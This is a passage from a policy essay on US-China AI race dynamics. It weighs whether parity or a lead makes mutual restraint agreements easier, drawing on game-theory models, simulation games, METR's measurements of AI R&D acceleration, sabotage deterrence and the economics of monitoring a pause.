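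Countries that spend heavily at parity might still accept a treaty. If parity makes the race more expensive, a treaty would save more money, which in the earlier bargaining example widened the range of terms that both countries would accept. But that spending also brings both countries closer to the breakthrough that each fears the other will make.

That matters because Koubi concludes that states can introduce a treaty restricting weapons research, if at all, only at the beginning of the race, before any major breakthrough. On Koubi's account, rivals who are roughly level because both have just started may still be able to agree. But when rivals are level because one has caught up late in the race, both are increasing their efforts and may already have missed their chance.

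The parity that many Americans saw in DeepSeek's R1 came late, after both countries had been developing advanced AI for years. Whether the window for an agreement had closed by then depends on what counts as a major breakthrough. An AI system that could do most AI research by itself would be a better candidate than a chatbot that rivals can match within months, because such a chatbot gives nobody a lasting advantage. If the research system is the right comparison, Koubi's argument favors an agreement before either country has one, even if they are already close in capability.

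### An experiment with paired players

Models of this kind derive behavior from assumptions about what rivals want. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how 338 people behaved when researchers paired them online to play companies in a technology race and paid them partly according to the result. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

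The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round. For example, a player who chose unsafe against a safe opponent earned 2.4 units, and the opponent earned 0.6.

Unsafe play created a chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The researchers set the maximum chance at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups. A player who chose unsafe every time faced the maximum, and one who did so half the time faced half of it.

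The average share of unsafe choices was 56 percent in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups, although the researchers had registered a prediction, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at 90 percent. The share was 64 percent in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. The data also did not support their prediction that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose unsafe.

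When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to follow their opponents. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Some of this could reflect differences between pairs, since two players who are both inclined to take risks will seem to be copying each other. In a model that allowed for differences between groups, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

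The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker still. Among players who had just chosen safe against a safe opponent, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in an otherwise identical one that left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, however, those further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again.

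None of this tests whether closeness makes people take more risks. Every pair began level, and the gap changed only through the players' own choices. The researchers compared players who were ahead with players who were behind. To test closeness, they would have had to compare small gaps with large ones, regardless of who was ahead, and preferably assign the gaps themselves. If falling behind does encourage risk-taking, the danger may come from a follower that sees a gap opening rather than from parity itself.

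The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is for rivals to restrain themselves without an agreement. In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each, compared with 6.8 if both always chose unsafe. A player whose opponent always chose safe could also expect more from always choosing safe than from always choosing unsafe. Players saw every move their opponent made, so nobody could cheat in secret. Yet more than half of their choices were unsafe.

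Players in the game could not negotiate a treaty, make a promise or agree on a penalty, so it cannot show whether close rivals would sign an agreement or keep one. The players' tendency to match each other could help or harm restraint, since they would copy a safe first move as well as an unsafe one. The game also left out the shared danger that gives AI rivals a reason to cooperate, because only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback.

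### Agreements made in a hurry

Some evidence about agreements comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the patterns that three facilitators noticed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

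Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Races often led to negotiations near the end, which usually failed to produce terms that both states could accept. When teams did draft an agreement quickly, defections often followed, and some games ended in cyberattacks or military conflict.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final technology together. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder when the teams had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity tried it anyway. In one example, a company signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the necessary safety research was complete, but kept advancing them in secret.

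The best results came when players recognized the danger early, spent years of game time building trust, and then made agreements with strong verification. This resembles Koubi's conclusion about treaties and weapons research, though the evidence is very different. It also suggests that haste, rather than closeness, may explain some of the failures. Teams that were level at the end had to negotiate just when a small advance was most valuable, and they had no time to set up inspections.

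These observations are much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The three facilitators had helped design the game and judged many of the players' moves. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory. Asking players about secret defection was an optional rule, and the question may have encouraged them to cheat. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to do so, but few players had experience governing a country.

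The facilitators also did not compare close games with lopsided ones. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that large differences in military or cyber power between the American and Chinese sides generally made the game world less stable. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

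## The view that one side's lead makes restraint easier

If close rivals feel they have no time for safety, a large lead might give the leader that time. People who favor a lead make two claims. The first is that a leader can slow down without anyone's consent, because the follower needs time to catch up. The second is that a leader can bargain from strength and offer the follower benefits for holding back. Only the second claim is about a mutual restraint agreement, which a leader may not need if the first is right.

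### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the first claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, and that having this much lead rather than a month or two would really matter. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected superintelligence about a year after AI reached roughly human level. On that timetable, a one-year lead would cover all of the most dangerous period, while a two-month lead would cover a sixth of it.

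Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, recommends that the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Armstrong's model gives this some support, because in it a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. But the leader in the model has no other rivals close behind. An American company may be two years ahead of Chinese developers but only weeks ahead of another American company. The national lead then gives it no extra time for precautions unless the American companies slow down together.

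Amodei's 2026 proposal for slower progress has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step alone. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development.

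Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown that long could exceed the current American lead, which Anthropic put at several months or more in May 2026, and could use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. A lead allows a longer pause if the follower depends heavily on copying the leader. In Gan's main scenario, a six-month lead allows a pause of about a year. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but this would be true only if something else, such as an agreement or a chip shortage, also slowed China.

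A leader that slows down to work on safety can use up its lead only once. After that, the two sides are level, and both have more capable systems than the follower had when the slowdown began. This may not matter if the safety work has succeeded by then, but if it hasn't, they are in the close race that the leader wanted to avoid.

The follower's behavior matters too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a risky technology. As in Armstrong's model, each state trades safety against its chance of winning, here by choosing how powerful a version to deploy. But it can also wait until it understands the technology better.

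Like the 2021 model by Stafford and others, this model implies that a gap makes the race safer when hostility is moderate but can make it more dangerous when hostility is high. The danger is that a very hostile follower who is close enough to catch up gambles on a version it doesn't fully understand, and the leader may take more risks in response. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may not risk getting caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may see cheating as the only way to win.

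A lead long enough to allow safety work may still be short enough to tempt a hostile follower into recklessness. Safety work can also raise the total risk, because a state may respond to a somewhat safer technology by deploying a more powerful version that it would previously have considered too dangerous. In the model, once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the risk, and this point comes sooner when the states are more hostile.

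### Bargaining from strength

The second claim grew out of an argument for keeping the lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that restricting China's access to chips could produce a "unipolar world", in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful AI. He considered this safer than a world with two AI powers because he expected China to put more of its talent and money into military uses. He wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

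By June 2026, Amodei had proposed a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips, economic benefits and defenses against AI attacks, coordinate their safety rules, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. The benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would grow over time, until countries with different political systems chose to meet the coalition's standards. Ideally, the whole world would join.

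One of those standards is that members reject the use of AI for repression. The Chinese government may find that harder to accept than any limit on AI development, so it could refuse to join the coalition but still be willing to sign a narrower agreement on safety.

Anthropic also claims that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage, which would give Washington leverage over AI governance and trade. It doesn't explain how the bargain would work, and a large advantage would also reduce Washington's need for a deal. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict.

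### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022) examine this difficulty in a formal model in *The IAEA Solution*, a paper they marked as preliminary. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have given up nuclear weapons to use nuclear energy.

In this model, two states accumulate knowledge of AI in whole steps, and the leader starts at least one step ahead. Transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race, lies at an unknown step. Each new discovery by the leader has the same chance of being that breakthrough. Each period has three stages.

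1. Each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery, which moves the state forward one step. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. The state that is ahead may give the other some or all of its extra knowledge. The recipient can use this safely because the leader has already tested it.

Each step of knowledge yields a benefit of α per period, which goes entirely to one state if only that state has the step and is split equally if both do. The first state to reach transformative AI receives an additional benefit in every later period, while the other suffers a loss.

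Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the breakthrough itself. If the leader ever fails to share, or the follower ever does research, both race from then on.

Under this deal, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting. No outside authority has to enforce the terms, because each state's threat to resume the race deters the other from breaking them.

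That threat is why the leader shares technology instead of sending money. If the leader sent money, the follower would fall further behind each year, until the leader could stop paying without fear of a serious race. The follower would foresee this and start racing before its threat lost force. The leader would foresee that and stop paying even earlier, so the deal could collapse before it began. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat. Payments can still work in some versions of the model, for example when discoveries are so rare that the gap widens slowly.

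### How large the gap can be

In Stafford and Trager's main example, α is 0.9. Research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. While a state does research, the resulting failures lower each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. The chances of winning in the table follow from these numbers.

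| Gap in steps | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | refuses | accepts | race |
| 2 | 24% | accepts | accepts | deal |
| 3 | 17% | accepts | refuses | race |

Both sides prefer the deal only at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager call this the **Goldilocks effect**. At a gap of one, the follower's chance of winning is too good to give up. At three or more, the leader is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

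A leader that is very far ahead can ignore the chance of losing. If it shares a discovery, its income from that discovery falls by 0.45 per period, from 0.9 to 0.45. If it refuses, the follower resumes research and the resulting failures reduce the leader's payoff by 0.25 per period, so the leader does better by refusing.

The follower keeps racing however far behind it is. A period of research costs the follower 1.25, including the cost of the failures the research causes, and gives it a 40 percent chance of a discovery worth 0.45 in every later period. With future income discounted by 5 percent per period, as in the example, that chance is worth about 3.4.

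With different numbers, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race (the **Hopeless Laggard effect**). If α is below about 0.33 and the other numbers stay the same, a distant follower gives up even without a deal, because research is no longer worthwhile. If α is between 0.33 and 0.5, the follower would race, but the leader prefers to share, because the failures would harm it more than sharing would. Above 0.5, a very large gap always leads to a race.

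Anthropic's claim that a larger lead improves the prospects for engagement therefore fits the model only if ordinary AI progress is worth fairly little, or if the leader is very worried about accidents in the follower's laboratories. The first condition looks doubtful. Amodei himself argued in 2025 that more intelligent models are so valuable that companies use every gain in efficiency to build even better ones. If he is right and the second condition also fails, stricter chip controls could widen the US lead over China so much that Washington would no longer want a deal.

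Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the follower accepts the deal at every gap, but the leader refuses at every gap because the penalty is too small to make it agree.

The model is less useful for rivals who are exactly level, because neither has any knowledge to trade. In some versions a gap of one step is enough for a deal, but Stafford and Trager warn that this may be only because knowledge in the model comes in whole steps. On a continuous scale, the follower might always refuse a deal within some range of very small gaps.

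The deal also differs from a joint pause in that the leader goes on to build transformative AI. In the model, transformative AI harms the loser but poses no danger to the winner, and the failures come from ordinary advances along the way. Because the agreement stops only one of the two sides, someone who fears that the leader will lose control of its own system would still have reason to worry, though the leader might have less reason to hurry.

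In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, the most dangerous follower is one that is behind but close enough to catch up. The leader in *The IAEA Solution* is willing to bargain with roughly the same kind of follower. The papers measure capability differently, so the two ranges may not match, but a gap that makes a deal possible may also be dangerous if the talks fail.

### The nuclear precedent for sharing

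Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without such weapons. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The objectors included several states that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then revised the draft and added two articles that guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United Nations General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968.

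The case shows that states can accept second place in one technology if they get enough in return. It is less certain how much technology sharing contributed. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one scholar, Swango, denies that the treaty was such a bargain, partly because the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries that had not joined. Some countries also had American or Soviet protection, which gave them another reason to do without the bomb.

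Sharing can also spread the capability it is supposed to contain. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that technology and trained staff from Atoms for Peace, an earlier American program, sometimes ended up in weapons projects. The problem may be worse in AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief and plan a cyberattack, whereas a civilian reactor is not itself a bomb.

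### Why a leader might press on

A leader may prefer to use its advantage to win. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that President Trump answered Amodei's proposal by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy agrees with Trump, and adds that outside inspections and the power to recall a model would hurt American developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy says China already leads in that market, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months, and by that measure the United States has no lead to give up by slowing down.

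Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that a temporary lead might become a durable one because AI can help build better AI. A leader that believes this has another reason to press on, because it would give up much more than a few months by slowing down.

Whether a leader should make that sacrifice depends on how much it fears its own technology. The likely winner in Roussel's model is willing to pause because it could lose control of its own AI by racing. A leader that worries mainly about its rival doesn't have this reason to pause. Amodei's position changed in this respect between his essays. In 2025 he was writing about Chinese power, but by September 2026 he feared that developers could lose control of AI systems that were helping to build their successors.

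Even a leader that wants to slow down may achieve little by doing so alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to verify that the others had stopped. That view doesn't rule out using a lead for extra testing, but it suggests that Anthropic sees unilateral restraint as a supplement to an agreement.

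### Why a follower might refuse

In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that is far enough behind always takes the deal, because its only alternative is a race it will almost certainly lose. Real governments have other options. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that Beijing might put "good-enough" AI into military and factory hardware while trying to stop the United States from turning better models into real-world power. A government that expects this to work has less reason to accept second place. In the worst case, it might attack, as the second-placed side did in some of the Intelligence Rising games.

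Supporters of a lead can reply that the follower doesn't have to accept second place in everything. It could receive medicines, economic benefits or security guarantees, as states without nuclear weapons did. China Books Review also proposes joint steps that don't depend on who is ahead. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and they could apply the same principle to biological threats that AI makes worse.

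Such an offer still faces Powell's problem of shifting power, because a follower that expects to fall further behind cannot be sure that the leader will keep honoring the terms. The technology-sharing deal solves this by holding the gap constant, but this requires the leader to deliberately keep a rival close, which is the opposite of what Anthropic recommends.

### When the follower asks for limits

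A leader may also suspect that a follower who welcomes an agreement is trying to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg make this argument about China, which in 2025 proposed a global plan for AI governance and a new international organization. They argue that Beijing is interested in limits partly because China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down, and partly because it intends to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and go as fast as possible.

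The first reason describes a real conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence of bad faith, because a follower can benefit from a limit and still comply with it. Whether the leader loses depends on the terms. The leader could test the follower's intentions by proposing a pause or the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, either of which would preserve the gap if both sides complied.

Dodge and Hochberg's second reason, that verification is impossible, is harder to answer. They argue that inspectors cannot count computing time, engineering talent or the files that make up a model the way they count missiles. Yet the chip controls they favor also depend on tracking hardware and cloud services, and they concede that current enforcement has gaps. If governments can improve that enforcement, some of the same methods could help verify an agreement.

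Stafford and Trager find that a technology-sharing deal can sometimes work even if the leader cannot detect the follower's secret research. The follower gains little by cheating when transformative AI is probably far away, or when its experiments are likely to cause damaging failures that would expose it. The deal fails when secret research offers a good enough chance of winning, so it is least secure near the breakthrough. They also consider the case where the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader can then promise to share one step of knowledge at a time on a fixed schedule. But if it runs out of discoveries to share, the follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating, and the deal may collapse even if the leader has not cheated.

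At parity, neither side would be asking for limits in order to catch up, which would remove Dodge and Hochberg's first reason for suspicion but not their second.

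## How much a small lead is worth

Goldstein and Salib expect close rivals to see that stopping makes sense, while Askell and colleagues expect each to be tempted to cheat. Much of their disagreement is about how much a country would gain from a small lead. A tie is a safe time to stop if a small lead gains a country almost nothing, but it is when cheating is most tempting if a small lead gains a great deal. The benefit of a lead can grow with its size in at least three ways.

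### Diminishing returns: more warheads

Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities even after being attacked, more warheads add little. Fearon applies this to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a far larger economy, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea or make it give up its weapons.

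Fearon doubts that AI will change this. To escape retaliation, a country would need a near-perfect missile defense, or would have to destroy its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, in an attack it had never tested. The rival could respond with decoys, or hide nuclear devices inside the attacker's territory. A country that led in AI might still seize land that a nuclear-armed rival cared less about, but it would have limited power to dictate terms.

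A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how little a small advantage does to make a first strike worthwhile. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, and the attacker would lose I by attacking and a further D if the enemy retaliated. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must exceed 910 when π is 10 percent. Doubling π to 20 percent would be a great technical achievement, but the prize would still have to exceed 405.

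If AI follows this curve, stopping is attractive at a tie and at most gaps, because the next advance brings little military gain to anyone. But leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Mueller warns in the same volume that a state might attack because it fears a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible.

### A threshold: the first working bomb

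*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a prize that requires finishing, just as an atomic bomb project that is 95 percent finished has produced no weapon. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most work. In the paper's model, two identical countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from 50 percent to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

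A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 20 percent, the gain is 3. The countries are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma if c is below 3 and a Stag Hunt if it is above 3.

The countries in this model are always level, so it cannot show the effect of closeness, but Emery-Xu's formula can. With decisiveness set to 5, an advance of 0.2 adds 23 percentage points to a country's chance of winning if it starts from a tie, but only 3 if it is already 0.6 ahead. On a threshold curve like this one, an advance helps most when rivals are level, so a tie makes stopping attractive only if the shared danger outweighs the temptation to pull ahead.

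The temptation to cheat is weaker while the threshold is far away. Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Suppose c is 2, a country answers cheating by accelerating from the next round on, and both countries earn the same in the meantime whatever they do. Cheating then gains a country one round's head start. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in that round, the head start is worth 0.3, and the country gives up 2 for it. Restraint fails only when the chance of arrival is above two-thirds per round, or when the other country is slow to notice the cheating.

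### Compounding returns: AI that speeds up AI research

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI may be a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, a country whose AI is 5 percent better might capture an extra 5 percent of world output, and one whose AI is 10 percent better might capture an extra 20 percent, so the second five points of advantage add 15. They conclude that a country already ahead has reason to race harder, but that level rivals are "on the flattest part of the utility curve", where a small lead gains least. A rival can also cancel that first small gain by matching the investment.

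This argument values a lead at its present size, but a lead can widen without extra effort if better AI makes research faster. Suppose a 1 percent lead doubles every four months. On a smooth curve through Goldstein and Salib's figures, a 1 percent lead is worth 0.2 percent of world output today. After a year it has grown to 8 percent and is worth almost 13 percent of world output. A country that foresees this growth will not regard the initial 1 percent lead as nearly worthless.

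Their point about matching investment holds up better, since a rival that sees a lead opening can respond while it is still small. So when returns compound, a tie makes stopping attractive to rivals who expect to see each other's first step, but the tie is dangerous if that step can be hidden.

### What a few months buy

One way to measure a lead is to compare the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If leader and follower are on the same trend, a lead of n months means the leader's time horizon is 2^(n/3.6) times the follower's.

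| Time horizons double every | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's trend for 2019 to 2025) | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1.8 months (if the pace doubled again) | 1.5 times | 10 times | 102 times |

The best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026. A follower six months behind would be at about eight and a half hours. As progress gets faster, the same lead in months also means a larger ratio between leader and follower.

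These ratios measure the length of tasks, not power over a rival. Nobody knows how long a task an AI system must complete before it gives its owner a military advantage. Both sides in this example would meet a threshold of five hours, and neither would meet one of a thousand hours. As long as both sides stay on the trend, the follower reaches every milestone six months after the leader, so a steady ratio doesn't mean that the lead is compounding.

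Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The estimates are also rough. In January 2026, METR put the upper bound for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.3 times its central estimate. Two rivals a month apart, whose time horizons differ by a factor of 1.2, could not tell from such estimates which was ahead.

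### Compounding against copying

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal data for eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI but was very uncertain about that figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence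 METR found most informative.

A leader that speeds up may not widen its lead, because its rivals may speed up too. Suppose two companies start level and only one doubles its pace. After a year, it has made two years of progress at the old rate and its rival has made one. The raw lead is then six months, and the catch-up time, without copying, is a year. If both double their pace, they remain level. METR's comparable benchmark figures were a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic and 1.4 times with all developers included. The difference might mean that Anthropic was extending its lead, but METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

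Copying tends to narrow a lead. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, which suggests the lead has not been widening rapidly throughout that period. But a three-year average could hide a recent change, and the speedup METR measured began only in late 2025.

Followers can copy a leader by learning from published research or by training their own models on the leader's outputs, a practice over which American companies and officials are in dispute with Chinese developers. They might also steal a model. Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that China very likely could steal one if it wanted to. A thief could then use the model to help with its own research.

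But a leader can keep its best research systems inside the company and guard them closely. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that rivals would learn from such details and that it can withhold them. If leaders can keep their methods secret, copying will slow just as AI takes over more of the research, and a small lead will be worth more than the record since 2023 suggests.

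### Threatening to sabotage a leader

Even a lead that widens by itself is worth little if rivals can end it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could begin with covert interference and escalate through cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers.

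As Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the reasoning, China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China, so both hold back. One defender of the proposal, replying to their article, suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. At that point, even a small lead in time could become a large one in capability. The defender expects the process to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt.

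A credible threat would remove the upper end of the compounding curve, so a small lead would be worth only its immediate benefits. Goldstein and Salib's claim about the flat part of the curve would then be correct.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would be credible. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a strike. The victim could rebuild a data center or move the work elsewhere. The attacker would also risk retaliation. In 2018 the United States indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, but they think that could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving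 itself very fast.

Other critics focus on timing, visibility and security. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence works only if outsiders can detect a stage of progress at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can see enough of each other's progress. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers made their projects resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

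Rivals might also carry out the threat instead of being restrained by it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single encounter between the United States and China. Each does best by sabotaging the other, although both economies would grow most if they cooperated. Adding the possibility of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

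If the threat did work, it would have some of the same effect as parity, because a leader could no longer count on reaching the decisive capability first, however far ahead its models were. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and be sufficiently able to sabotage them. Rivals would therefore need a rough balance in espionage and cyberattack. A large lead in AI could upset that balance, since AI can improve both cyberattack and defense. The standoff is therefore likely to be most reliable between rivals who are already close in AI capability.

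The standoff would also restrain the two sides only near the red line. Below it, both could keep racing and cutting corners on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to lead to verification, and it may not last without some. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that states could agree to concentrate their computing power, disclose where it is and leave it unprotected, so that each project stays open to attack. That would be a mutual restraint agreement too, and each side would have to check that the other had not built a hidden or hardened data center.

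## Whether equals can catch cheating in time

A country that would gain a lot from a small lead may still keep an agreement if its rival would probably discover a breakout and respond before it succeeded. Gan works out how long the rival would have to respond, how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive, and whether both countries would pay for it.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

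In the main scenario of Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both countries agree to a three-year pause but the follower secretly carries on from the first day, the leader has 12 months to discover this and restart before it loses its lead.

A breakout that begins later in the pause leaves the leader less time to respond, because the pause stops research on new capabilities while both countries go on building data centers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root. A secret program that starts a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and catches up in 8.6 months. One that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. Comparing the two countries' models would show the same gap throughout those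 two years, even though the leader's time to respond had fallen by more than half since the first day.

### The price of deterrence

In the example from the first section, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond. Suppose inspectors discover secret programs at an average rate of m per month, and the response window is w months. A program goes undiscovered for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), in which case the cheating country gets 3.2. If inspectors find the program in time, the rival restarts its research and the cheating country gets 1.0.

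Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better if the chance of escape is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding the program in time. With a 12-month window, they would have that chance even if they took 31 months on average to find a program.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring, which costs each of them 27m in the example. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the **critical window**.

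| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, neither country finds the agreement worthwhile because each would get a payoff of 1.0 by racing, although enough monitoring would still deter cheating. The turning point comes at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

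That date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and a breakout begun after that could not succeed before the planned end of the pause. At twice the cost, the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the date moves earlier, to month 10.9. It moves later, to month 25.5, if the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, because cooperation is then safer and worth more to both sides.

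### Making the rivals more alike

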